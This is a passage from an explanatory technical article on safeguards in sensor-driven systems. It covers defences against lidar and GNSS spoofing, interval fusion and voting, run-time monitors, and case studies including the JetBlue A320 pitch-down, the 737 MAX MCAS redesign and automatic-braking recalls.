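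The second check makes a false match less likely. In an invented example, a random false pair has a 5% chance of matching the interval and a 10% chance of matching the ratio. Among 100 independent false pairs, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4% with the interval check alone and 39% with both. Tighter tolerances would reject more false pairs, but also more genuine echoes distorted by noise.

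In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 m away, the method preserved 73% of the measurements under attack, whereas none survived without it. Nonaka and colleagues applied the strength check afterwards, to data from two separate scans, so they have not yet shown that it works in real time. They tested only one type of attack, and stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence.

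Sato and colleagues point out that strengthening authentication with extra pulses requires more laser power, which could endanger eyes, and that using power for authentication shortens the lidar's range. Authentication also doesn't help against a deceptive object like the traffic cone, which reflects the lidar's genuine pulses, and it can't be used with an ordinary camera, which emits no signal of its own.

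### Checking readings against physics

Physical consistency checks test for relationships that a false signal fails to reproduce. If a radar reports an object 30 m away, closing at a steady 10 m/s, the distance a tenth of a second later should be 29 m. A false echo that appears at 29.8 m instead does not match its own reported speed. A solid object should also block the lidar's view of whatever is behind it.

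Checks between sensors can compare a vehicle's movements as well as numerical readings. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes comparing the manoeuvre implied by the satellite positions with what the cameras show. If the positions indicate a right turn while the cameras show the car going straight, one of them is wrong. This could catch a false route whose speeds look plausible, but not a sideways drift of a few centimetres per reading, because the positions would still appear to show the car going straight.

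### Combining ranges when a sensor may lie

Marzullo's interval method limits the effect of false readings without identifying the sensors that produced them. Each of n sensors reports a range that should contain the true value, and the designer assumes that at most f of these ranges do not. The method finds all values that lie in at least n − f ranges and returns the span from the lowest to the highest.

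Suppose three sensors report ranges of 48–52, 49–53 and 20–24, and at most one range is false. The true value must lie in at least two of the ranges, so it is between 49 and 52. Averaging the midpoints would give 41, which is outside all three ranges.

With n sensors, the method tolerates f compromised ones if n is at least 2f + 1, so three sensors tolerate one and five tolerate two. The result then contains the true value and is no wider than the widest reported range, though that range may come from a compromised sensor. If the third sensor reported 40–60, the result would be 48–53, wider than either uncompromised sensor's range. To guarantee a result no wider than some uncompromised sensor's range, n must be at least 3f + 1, which means four sensors to tolerate one compromised sensor.

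A false reading close to the true value does more damage than an absurd one. Suppose a plant shuts down above 52.5. If the third sensor reports 51–55, the combined result becomes 49–53, and the system can no longer tell whether the limit has been crossed. If two of the three sensors give false readings, the result is no longer guaranteed to contain the true value. For example, a correct reading of 48–52 and false readings of 20–24 and 21–25 give 21–24.

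The guarantee also requires every honest sensor's range to contain the true value. If two honest sensors give independent 95% ranges, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one range misses it. Designers therefore need wider ranges or more sensors.

Yes/no votes need the same minimum of 2f + 1 sensors, but even then a compromised sensor raises their error rates. In this table, each uncompromised sensor detects 95% of events and has a 1% false-alarm rate, and the compromised sensor always gives the wrong answer.

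| Vote | False alarms, all honest | Misses, all honest | False alarms, one liar | Misses, one liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 1.4% |

A system can also try to identify sensors that send false reports from their past reports, but an attacker may have them report truthfully part of the time to avoid detection. Kallas (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, treats the problem as a game between the attacker and the system. In some simulations with 20 sensors, no pair of fixed strategies was stable, so the equilibrium required choosing strategies at random.

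### When rejecting data helps the attacker

Sensors often disagree when no one is attacking them. Suppose a camera and a lidar disagree once in 1,000 decisions, while an attack occurs once in 10 million. Even if every attack causes a disagreement, only about one disagreement in 10,000 is due to an attack.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how an attacker can use mirrors to make a lidar detect an object the camera can't see. The mismatch resembles a camera failing in poor light, so the car may brake hard to be safe. If the designer makes the car ignore such mismatches, it will also ignore real obstacles that only the lidar detects.

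An attacker can also deny a system good data, without getting it to accept false data, by disturbing a good sensor just enough to fail a consistency check. If the system then excludes that sensor and has only two left, it can no longer use a majority vote to identify a false reading from one of them.

Permanently excluding a sensor can let a brief attack have a lasting effect. The A330's computers, for example, ignored a unit's air data for the rest of the flight after about a second of disagreement, which is sensible if the unit is broken. A system that may face attackers can instead readmit a sensor once it has agreed with independent sensors for a set time. An attacker then has to keep interfering to keep the sensor out, although a faulty sensor that works intermittently may also get back in. Until the sensor is readmitted, the system depends on its fallback action.

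## Safeguards between the decision and the action

Even a good trigger rule will produce some wrong decisions, so a designer can place further safeguards along the path from the sensors to the brakes or control surfaces. The table lists them roughly in the order they act.

| Safeguard | Catches | Misses | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity check on each input | Impossible, frozen or out-of-character readings | False readings that look normal | Up to about a second |
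| Comparison of redundant channels | One channel that departs from the others | Errors that the channels share | However long a disagreement must last |
| Independent monitor | Dangerous commands, whatever their cause | Dangers that its own sensors don't show | Little, unless it switches controllers |
| Authority limit | Nothing, but it reduces the harm from errors | Harm within the limit | None, but the response to a real emergency may be too weak |
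| Fallback action | Nothing, but it takes over once a check finds a fault | Faults that no check has found | The time needed to switch over |
| Human confirmation or override | Errors that a person can recognise in time | Errors that need a faster response | Seconds to minutes |

### Checking inputs and comparing channels

The simplest validity checks use physical limits. If the pressure in a tank can rise by at most 2 units a second, a reading that jumps by 5 units in a tenth of a second must be wrong. This check misses slow errors, such as a gauge that drifts by one unit an hour.

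A check for frozen sensors rejects readings that are too steady. Suppose a gauge reports ten times a second in steps of 0.1, and its readings vary randomly around a steady pressure with a standard deviation of 1. Five identical readings in a row then occur by chance about once a day, and seven in a row about once every two years. Requiring seven instead of five delays detection by 0.2 seconds and removes nearly all the false rejections.

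Comparing channels can reveal errors that look normal in a single channel. Working out which channel is wrong usually takes a third source, which need not be another physical sensor. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes virtual redundancy, in which software estimates a missing value from related measurements, such as an aircraft's attitude and acceleration. The estimate is no more independent of the channels being compared than the measurements used to calculate it.

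These checks usually examine data as it enters the computer. They can't catch an error that arises later, inside the computer itself.

### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and clear weather. It lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to the NTSB's account, reproduced on the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

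Wise (2026) reports in *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* that the sensors showed no sign of a defect. Suspicion fell on the elevator aileron computers (ELACs). One of the aircraft's two ELACs controls the elevators while the other monitors it and can take over. The airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, identifies ELAC 2 as the cause, and mechanics replaced it.

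The NTSB has been more cautious. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, an early notice published by France's accident investigation agency, BEA, describes a pitch-down of four to five seconds that probably occurred during a switchover between ELACs. The NTSB's later preliminary account doesn't mention radiation, but cites an Airbus assessment that found a concern with the ELAC software design, a "possible contributing factor".

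The radiation explanation comes from the manufacturer, Airbus (2025), which announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle that hits a chip can flip a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. If a computer stores an angle of 2.3° as the number 23, flipping a single bit can turn it into 279, or 27.9°. A check on the sensor would not catch this, because the value was correct when it arrived.

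The word "intense" is doubtful. In *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025) found that the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude that day. A large increase came nearly two weeks later, on 11 November. *Single event upset*, from Belgium's solar-research centre, SIDC, reports that most experts consider a high-energy cosmic ray a more likely cause than a solar storm. If they are right, grounding aircraft during solar storms would not prevent the problem, because cosmic rays arrive all the time.

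Three injured passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the ELACs. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers point to the BEA notice, which mentions a switchover but not radiation. However, the notice describes when the pitch-down probably happened, and a flipped bit could itself have led to a switchover. In Wise's account, the second ELAC took over to end the dive, so the order of events is also unclear. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) still described an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor, and the NTSB had not issued a final report when Wise's article appeared in August.

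On 28 November 2025, before the cause was proven, the regulators ordered airlines to replace the suspect ELAC version, L104, with the earlier L103+ before further passenger flights. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the fix. CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* cited industry sources who said that airlines only had to restore the earlier software on about two-thirds of them. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that about 550 American aircraft might need the change, at three hours of work each. In the worst case, the fault could have overloaded the aircraft's structure, so even a small probability of that justified such a quick repair.

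L104 had been a safety improvement. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists it among changes that maintain the availability of the aircraft's flight-envelope protections, the automatic limits that prevent stalls and other dangerous states. Going back to L103+ to remove one danger therefore meant losing some protection against another.

Programmers can protect data by storing it more than once. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes software for the A380's landing gear that kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every bit inverted. If a particle changed one copy, the software could restore it from the others. This takes very little time, but it doesn't help if the value was already wrong when the software copied it. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind, and without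 a cross-check by another channel, but calls this a guess.

The comparison needs to be fast because people get hurt before the aircraft is in danger. If the cabin accelerates downwards at 1.5 g, an unbelted passenger with 1 m of headroom hits the ceiling in about 0.6 seconds. A comparison that waits a second to confirm a disagreement may save the aircraft but come too late to protect that passenger.

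### Run-time assurance and the monitor's own errors

A monitor that examines the commands can catch errors from any earlier stage. In run-time assurance, a complex controller, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the system. A simpler monitor checks whether each command from the controller would keep the system within safe limits. If not, the monitor blocks the command or switches to a backup controller simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

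The monitor must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 5 m/s and its backup controller brakes at 2.5 m/s², so it needs 5 m to stop. If detection and switching take 0.3 seconds, the robot covers another 1.5 m, and the measured distance may be 0.5 m too long. The monitor must therefore switch when an obstacle appears to be 7 m away. If the monitor uses the same camera as the main controller, it will miss whatever that camera misses.

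Switching to the backup also carries a risk, because the backup may fail. Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues analysed this problem in *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems*, using the Swedish Gripen fighter as an example. The aircraft's monitor compares the main navigation system with a backup that has its own motion sensors.

Let p₁ be the probability that the main channel fails during a use, p₂ the probability that the backup fails, d the share of main-channel failures that the monitor catches, and f the probability of a false switch when the main channel is working. If the backup fails independently of the main channel and the monitor, the probability of total failure is

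p₁(1 − d) + p₁ × d × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × f × p₂

Suppose the main channel fails once in 1,000 uses and the backup once in 100, and the monitor catches 95% of the main channel's failures.

| How the system fails | No monitor | 1% false switches | 10% false switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main channel fails and the system doesn't switch | 0.100% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Main channel fails, system switches, backup fails | – | 0.001% | 0.001% |
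| Main channel works, system switches anyway, backup fails | – | 0.010% | 0.100% |
| Total | 0.100% | 0.016% | 0.106% |

At a false-switch rate of 1%, the monitor prevents five out of six failures. At 10%, the system is slightly worse than with no monitor, because it often switches from a good channel to one that is ten times less reliable. The break-even rate is about 9.4%.

Gustafsson and colleagues also derived the best threshold for the monitor. It should switch when the likelihood ratio of its evidence exceeds

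(1 − p₁) × p₂ / ((1 − p₂) × p₁)

which is about 10 in this example. Put differently, the system should switch once the main channel is more likely to have failed than the backup is to fail. Here that means a probability above 1%.

Some monitors should not exist. If the backup is always more reliable than the channel it replaces, the system should use the backup all the time. In another example, the original configuration can tolerate the failure of the supervised sensor because a second sensor still works. If the replacement is less reliable than that second sensor, even a correct switch makes the system less safe.

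These error rates apply to a whole use, such as a flight, rather than to a single decision. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in a one-hour flight. To keep false switches to 1% of flights, the monitor can switch falsely in only about one in 3.6 million decisions, if the decisions are independent.

The independence assumption matters just as much. If a shared power supply or a common software fault makes the backup fail in 30% of main-channel failures, the probability of total failure, with 1% false switches, rises from 0.016% to 0.043%.

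### Authority limits and the Boeing 737 MAX

An authority limit reduces the harm from errors that no check has caught, including errors by the monitor, but it also weakens correct actions. If a car brakes falsely for one second at 10 m/s², it loses 36 km/h. With a cap of 4 m/s², it loses 14 km/h. But if the car is travelling at 54 km/h and there is a real obstacle 20 m ahead, full braking stops it in about 11 m, while with capped braking it hits the obstacle at 29 km/h. Braking in steps, as production cars do, reduces this trade-off if full braking requires stronger evidence than partial braking.

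The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of limiting each action but not their sum. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that carries the elevators, to lower the nose when the angle of attack seemed too high. Two of these aircraft crashed soon after takeoff, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2020) describes how a single false reading led to repeated commands. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor and moved the stabiliser nose-down when that sensor wrongly reported a high angle. Pilots could correct this with their electric trim switches, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If each command moved it by 2 units and the pilots undid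 1 unit each time, it would be 5 units out after five cycles, although no command had exceeded 2. In the accidents, the stabiliser moved so far that the crews could no longer counter it with the elevators alone.

The FAA identified seven problems, and Boeing and the sensor's manufacturer made changes to address them:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One false sensor reading could activate MCAS | The software uses both angle-of-attack sensors |
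| MCAS could act again and again on the same false reading | It acts once, and can act again only after the angle has returned to a low value |
| Repeated commands could overpower the elevators | MCAS stops while the elevators can still control the aircraft |
| Crews could not manage the stabiliser and the many other effects of the failure | Boeing revised or added eight procedures and proposed extra training |
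| The warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display | The warning is standard |
| A very rare computer fault could move the stabiliser and required a quick response from the pilots | A monitor compares the flight-control computers and shuts down wrong commands |
| A repair had left a sensor miscalibrated, and nobody noticed | The repair manual requires an independent final check, and airlines had to test both sensors before each aircraft returned to service |

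Boeing's redesign of MCAS on the 737 MAX combines almost every type of safeguard in this section. According to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, MCAS now ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5°. This comparison makes a false activation less likely, and the limits on MCAS make it survivable if one still occurs.

Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000, and 1% of these failures have a shared cause. Both sensors would then read falsely high on about one flight in 10 million, 100 times less often than a single sensor. The limits on MCAS remain important for those flights. Requiring the sensors to agree also makes MCAS unavailable whenever they disagree, but this matters little on most flights because MCAS acts only at high angles of attack.

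Boeing has since added checks on each sensor's behaviour, and its *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors. One checks that the angle-of-attack vane reads near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed after takeoff. Another checks for signs of a bird strike, when the vane can swing to a very high value and its anti-ice heater loses current. If a check fails, the software blocks the reading or substitutes a default value, and the pilots see which side has failed.

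Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and concluded that the new monitors would have caught every past sensor failure. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Boeing doesn't say how many failures there were. If there were 30, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. The engineers may also have known about some of those failures when they designed the monitors. Boeing also doesn't say how many healthy sensors the monitors would have rejected.

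The upgrade will arrive first on the 737-10, which Boeing in June 2026 expected to certify that year. A US law described in the Federal Register (2025) bans operating any 737 MAX without such a system or an equivalent, starting three years after that certification.

### Fallback actions on the ground and in flight

When a check finds a fault, the system needs a safe response. This is easiest to provide where stopping is safe, because a factory press or a slow-moving cart can stop without accurate sensor data. Engineers can even design the brake to engage if the power fails.

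Road vehicles are an intermediate case. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, so it needs enough working sensors to reach the roadside. An emergency-braking system with a blocked camera can switch itself off and warn the driver. The driver is then no worse off than in a car without the system, unless they have come to rely on it.

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep controlling it until it lands, using whatever data remains. If the fallback has a 1% chance of failing each hour and the nearest airport is three hours away, it has about a 3% chance of failing before landing. A fallback that is adequate for a vehicle that can stop in ten seconds may be inadequate for an aircraft.

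Designers therefore reduce the system's functions in steps. On older Airbus designs, the autopilot switched off if it had fewer than two consistent sources of airspeed, which could suddenly leave startled pilots to fly by hand. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes an upgrade that keeps it running:

| Air data still available | What the autopilot can do |
|---|---|
| One air-data unit | Keep flying the aircraft, but not land it automatically |
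| Only an estimated backup speed | Follow values that the pilots select, but not land automatically |
| None | Hold level flight and heading, with flaps and landing gear retracted |

The backup speed is an example of virtual redundancy. The wings must produce enough lift to support the aircraft, and at a given angle of attack they produce that amount at only one speed. The computer can therefore estimate the speed from the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the acceleration. The estimate is accurate to within 15 knots, and the display strikes through the last digit so that pilots don't treat the speed as exact.

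This works well when ice blocks the tubes that measure airspeed, because the estimate doesn't use them, but errors in the angle-of-attack sensors make it inaccurate. If such an error makes the computer overestimate the wing's lift at a given speed by 10%, the computer will estimate a speed of about 238 knots for an aircraft flying at 250.

A system also needs a rule for when to switch back from a fallback to the normal source. Airbus reports that when airspeed tubes freeze in flight, the problem is usually temporary, so pilots of its aircraft can return to the normal speed display when the data recovers. Switching back reduces the time the aircraft depends on the less accurate source, but doing so too early would expose it to the original fault again.

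### Human confirmation and override

A person can recognise errors that the designer did not anticipate, but only with enough time and information. An emergency stop that must begin within half a second leaves no time for human review.

The 737 MAX shows how weak a human safeguard can be even when there is more time. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself. The second aircraft crashed four months later. The FAA then required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Pilots can still override parts of the system. At the insistence of Canada's regulator, Boeing added a switch that silences a false stall warning, whose constant noise and vibration can make the aircraft harder to fly.

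Checking a warning can also create a new danger. On 20 June 2026, an American Airlines jet in Boston began its takeoff and stopped after eight seconds because of an error message. Cooper (2026) reports in *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm* that the pilots checked their systems, found that the alarm was false and started again 23 seconds later. By then, a Delta jet was about to land on an intersecting runway. The Delta crew aborted the landing, and the two aircraft came within 670 feet (about 200 m) of each other. The controller had also lost track of the American jet, so the delay was not the only cause. But the pilots had not confirmed that the runway was still clear when they checked that the aircraft was working.

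Human review can be harmful even when it removes most false alarms. In the earlier worked example, the system raises 31 false alarms for each event and misses 5.7% of events, at an average cost of 88 units. Suppose a reviewer rejects 95% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real alarms. False alarms fall to fewer than two per event, but the miss rate rises to 10.4% and the average cost to 106 units. Even ignoring the cost of delay, review would reduce the average cost only if the reviewer rejected fewer than about 3% of real alarms. A designer who adds a reviewer should therefore consider lowering the system's threshold, since the reviewer can remove many of the extra false alarms.

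A correct review can't prevent a mistaken response if its result doesn't reach the people who act. On 20 October 2025, software that searches security-camera images for guns raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. TechCrunch reported that month, citing a statement from the principal, that the school system's security staff had reviewed and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't immediately realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police handcuffed and searched the student and found no weapon.

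This system used only camera images, so it provides no evidence about sensor fusion. It is still a good test of human confirmation, because the reviewers made the right decision and the police came anyway. The principal received the alert without the reviewers having to approve it first, and anyone who missed the cancellation could still act on it. Suppose reviewers correctly cancel 99% of false alerts, but in 10% of those cases someone doesn't see the cancellation and calls the police. The police then respond to about 11% of false alerts, nearly always because someone missed a cancellation.

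One remedy is to withhold the alert from the people who call the police until a reviewer confirms it. This delays the response if there really is a gun, and the warning may never arrive if the reviewer is away from the desk. The other remedy is to warn everyone at once and allow a cancellation, which is faster but works only if the cancellation reaches everyone. A school that chooses the faster design can reduce the risk of a missed cancellation by showing the current status on the alert and having staff check it before they call the police.

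## Monitoring the system in service and changing its settings

A trigger rule that works well at release can perform worse after a software update, a repair or a move to different roads. The people responsible for it need data from service to notice this, and must then change presets in machines the public is already using.

### What to record

For each activation, the system should save the raw sensor data from several seconds before and after it, each sensor's own detections, the score over time, and what the driver did with the pedals. It should also save the location, the state of its data links, and every preset in force, including thresholds, timers, sensor mounting positions and the software version. The state of the data links matters because a communications fault explained three of the five false votes in ShakeAlert's December 2025 alert. Engineers can then use the raw data to check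 whether there was an obstacle, and the presets to rerun the exact rule that triggered the activation.

Without such a record, a dispute over an activation can last for years. In January 2025, NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) stepped up an investigation of Honda Insight and Passport cars that owners said had braked for no reason. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Honda suggested that some customers didn't understand the system's limitations. Many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal.

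Location matters because some false activations recur at particular places. Daimler Truck North America's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025), a letter to truck owners, warns of an overpass near Louisville where the emergency brakes may engage, but only southbound and least often in the far-right lane. If each driver crossed it only once, their reports would seem to describe a random fault, but a map of the activations would show them clustered at the overpass.

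The system should also record near-activations, when the score falls just short of the threshold. From a log of activations alone, engineers can tell which ones a higher threshold would have prevented, but not which ones a lower threshold would have added. In the earlier worked example, where the threshold is 3.42, recording every scene that scores above 3.0 would save about 135 background scenes per 100,000 decisions instead of 31, and would capture 60% of the events that the system misses. To capture the rest, the system also needs to save data at other times, such as when the driver brakes hard, or at random during ordinary driving.

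If all the sensors fail to detect an obstacle, the system's own record may show an empty road. A recorder with separate sensors could provide a record to compare it with. *NHTSA Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Research* (Svenson, 2025) describes a project to build a "ground truth" recorder for tractor-trailers. The data must also survive a crash. Bendix, which makes braking systems for trucks, warns that fire, impact or loss of power can make the data in its control units irretrievable.

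### Why complaints undercount errors

Where vehicles don't report activations automatically, complaints are often the only count. Besides the Honda file, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on Tesla and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on Daimler's Freightliner and Western Star trucks show how few of them reach the regulator:

| Investigation | Reports to NHTSA | Reports to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 1,182 | 25,731 |
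| Daimler trucks | 32 | 345 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 106 | 412 |

The manufacturers' counts are incomplete too. The two Honda counts add up to 518 but cover only 475 different vehicles, so about 43 vehicles appear in both. Honda knew of only 41% of the vehicles whose owners complained to NHTSA. If it knew of the same share of all vehicles whose drivers had a complaint, the total would be about 1,000. The true number is probably higher, because someone who complains to one organisation is more likely to complain to the other, and many drivers complain to nobody.

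Investigators often count vehicles rather than events. In another Honda investigation, covering the CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted each vehicle once, although some owners reported repeated braking. Owners may not think short activations are worth reporting. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority of its trucks' false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph (8 km/h). Transport Topics' *Collision Avoidance Systems Succeed in NHTSA Field Test* reports that false braking was much shorter, on average, than other automatic braking.

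Misses are harder to detect, because the driver usually brakes in time and never learns that the system would not have acted. In that field test, which followed 150 trucks for NHTSA, researchers had 6,000 activations to analyse. But in over 3 million miles (4.8 million km), the trucks had no rear-end crash of the type the systems should prevent, so the researchers had no crash to examine for a miss.

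A serious fault can therefore go unreported. In March 2020, Volvo recalled 121,605 cars in the United States because their software lacked code for a new piece of hardware and their emergency braking might not engage. Volvo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20V-144* (2020), lists no customer reports. Page (2020), in *Volvo recalls 750,000 cars globally amidst concerns about faulty emergency braking*, reports that FDM, a Danish motoring organisation, found the fault during a road test in late 2019, when Volvo had been building affected cars since January.

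Two recalls by Altec, which builds utility trucks, show the same contrast between unexpected and delayed braking. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V247* (2026) covers 36 trucks that Altec may have built with the radar rotated 180°, which could cause unexpected braking. The oldest dated from January 2025, and an owner complained in March 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V541* (2026) covers 55 trucks on which Altec moved the radar without recalibrating the system, which could delay braking. Some dated from 2019, but Altec had received no complaints when an audit found the error in June 2026. With so few trucks, chance may explain part of the difference.

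Crash statistics offer indirect evidence. *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), from the insurers' research institute IIHS, compared crashes per mile at 62 trucking companies. Trucks with automatic emergency braking had 12% fewer crashes than trucks with neither automatic braking nor warnings. This figure estimates the overall benefit but doesn't show how many of the remaining crashes the brakes should have prevented.

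### An alarm limit for false activations

Suppose a manufacturer's specification allows one false activation per 10 million km, and its fleet of about 180,000 cars drives 50 million km a week. The specification then implies five false activations a week. If they are independent, the probability of exactly n in a week follows the Poisson distribution:

P(n) = e⁻⁵ × 5ⁿ / n!

Adding the terms from n = 12 upwards gives about 0.5%, so a week with 12 or more should trigger an investigation. If the true rate stays at five, such a week will occur by chance about once every three and a half years.

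If the true rate doubles, the weekly count has a 30% chance of reaching the limit each week, so the alarm takes about three weeks on average. Smaller increases take longer to detect. If the rate rises by half, four weekly checks have only a 28% chance of detecting the increase. A single count over the same four weeks, with a limit of 30, has a 52% chance and causes about as many unnecessary investigations. A manufacturer can run both checks if it accepts a few more unnecessary investigations.

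The count of false activations should come from logs rather than complaints. If only one false activation in 20 leads to a complaint, the fleet produces about one complaint a month. The weekly limit would then have to be at least three complaints for normal weeks to reach it less than 1% of the time, and the check would take more than a year, on average, to detect a doubling in false activations.

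An unusually quiet week also deserves attention. If the fleet has been averaging five false activations a week, one with none has a probability of 0.7%. The logging may have failed, or the scores may have drifted downwards, which would cause more misses.

The weekly limit on activations has to be adjusted for the distance driven. If holiday traffic raises the expected number of activations to six, a week with 12 or more becomes nearly four times as likely. Separate limits for each model, region and software version make a problem easier to locate, but 20 limits, each with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a week when nothing is wrong, would together cause about five unnecessary investigations a year. Repeated activations at one place aren't independent, so the manufacturer should count locations as well as activations.

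### Hyundai, Paccar and Tesla

Four cases of unwanted braking had different causes and called for different responses:

| Case | Cause | Vehicles | Reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai, May 2026 | Camera software tuned to brake too readily | 421,078 | 376, including 4 crashes | Recall to retune the software |
| Paccar, November 2026 | Wrong preset for the radar's position | More than 6,000 | 8 | Recall to update the radar software |
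| Tesla emergency braking, October 2021 | Communication error between two chips | 11,728 | 39 | Software fix within two days |
| Tesla cruise control and driver assistance, 2022–2026 | Not established | 695,000 | About 25,900 | Investigation closed without a recall |

Hyundai had set its trigger rule badly. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), describes the camera software as "conservatively tuned", which meant the car could brake earlier than the driver expected. In each of the four crashes, the vehicle behind hit the Hyundai.

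Hyundai began investigating in January 2025 after an owner complained to NHTSA. It reproduced the braking that June, analysed data transmitted by customers' cars from July, and tested new software in February 2026. It began installing the software in new cars in March 2026 but did not decide on a recall until 11 May, after feedback from NHTSA. It planned to notify owners in July.

The actual rate of false activations is hard to estimate from the 376 reports because drivers may not have reported every event. Suppose that, over the 18 months in which the reports arrived, an average of half of these vehicles were on the road and each drove 40 km a day. Together they would have covered about 4.6 billion km. A system with one false activation per 10 million km would produce about 460 over that distance. The Hyundais were within that limit if drivers reported every event, but exceeded it 16-fold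 if drivers reported only one in 20.

In the Paccar trucks, the rule was correct but used a wrong value for the radar's position. Raising the braking threshold would have been the wrong repair, because the trucks would still have misplaced objects from the left lane and would also have braked later for real obstacles. Land Line reports that Paccar estimates that only 0.1% of the recalled trucks are affected. That is six or seven trucks, about as many as had already prompted reports, so the estimate may leave out trucks whose drivers haven't noticed a problem.

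The long Tesla investigation concerned braking while cruise control or driver assistance was on, not emergency braking. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data matched its mid-2021 switch from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said it had not concluded that no defect exists.

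Reports fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two updates in early 2022 to address the braking. They may well have helped, but NHTSA gives no braking rates from before and after them. Publicity also affected the count. NHTSA had 314 complaints when it opened the investigation in February 2022, so nearly three-quarters of the 1,182 complaints in total came later. As attention faded, drivers may have stopped reporting braking that still occurred.

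Comparing different systems on the same vehicles gives better evidence. In the Daimler investigation, three versions of the company's own braking system had similar claim rates, while Wabco's competing system, OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate on the same truck models. But OnGuard could have a lower rate only because it brakes less readily, in which case it might also miss more obstacles.

### Changing a threshold

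A team that wants to change a threshold or another preset should:

1. Record the old and new values, the reason for the change, and the hardware to which it applies.
2. Replay old incidents with both values, including real emergencies in which the system braked correctly.
3. Recalculate the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, using recordings that played no part in choosing the new value.
4. Run the new value silently, then release it to a small part of the fleet, then to larger parts.
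5. Keep the old version ready to restore, and decide in advance how many false activations will stop the release.

The hardware list matters because the same update may not suit every vehicle. Land Line's *Recalled, repaired, recalled again* describes more than 2,000 Daimler trucks that received a software fix for a brake-valve problem even though their axle configuration required new valves. After an update, each vehicle should also send back the presets it is using so that the manufacturer can compare them with its production records. This check could catch a radar position setting that has reverted to its default before the error makes the truck brake for something in another lane.

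Tesla's 2021 case shows the value of a staged release. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), Tesla released an update late on Saturday 23 October to a limited group of drivers testing its self-driving software. When some cars woke from standby, a communication error made the camera software calculate false speeds for nearby vehicles, which could trigger the emergency brakes. The first reports came on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the remaining installations and either restored earlier software or switched off emergency braking on affected cars. It began releasing a fix on Monday morning and knew of no crashes.

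Switching off emergency braking removed some protection, but probably not much. At 40 km a day each, 11,728 cars drive about 470,000 km a day. If emergency braking prevents one crash per 10 million km, a day without it would lead to about 0.05 more crashes.

A small first stage can detect only severe faults. In the fleet of 180,000, 1% of the cars would have 0.05 false activations a week at the specified rate. Two in a week would be good reason to stop the release, because that would happen only 0.1% of the time if the rate hadn't changed. But if the update made false activations ten times as common, there would be only a 9% chance of seeing two in the first week. With 10% of the fleet and a rule to stop at four, the chance of detecting the same fault in a week rises to 73%. The cars should come from different regions. A release in summer can't reveal a problem with snow.

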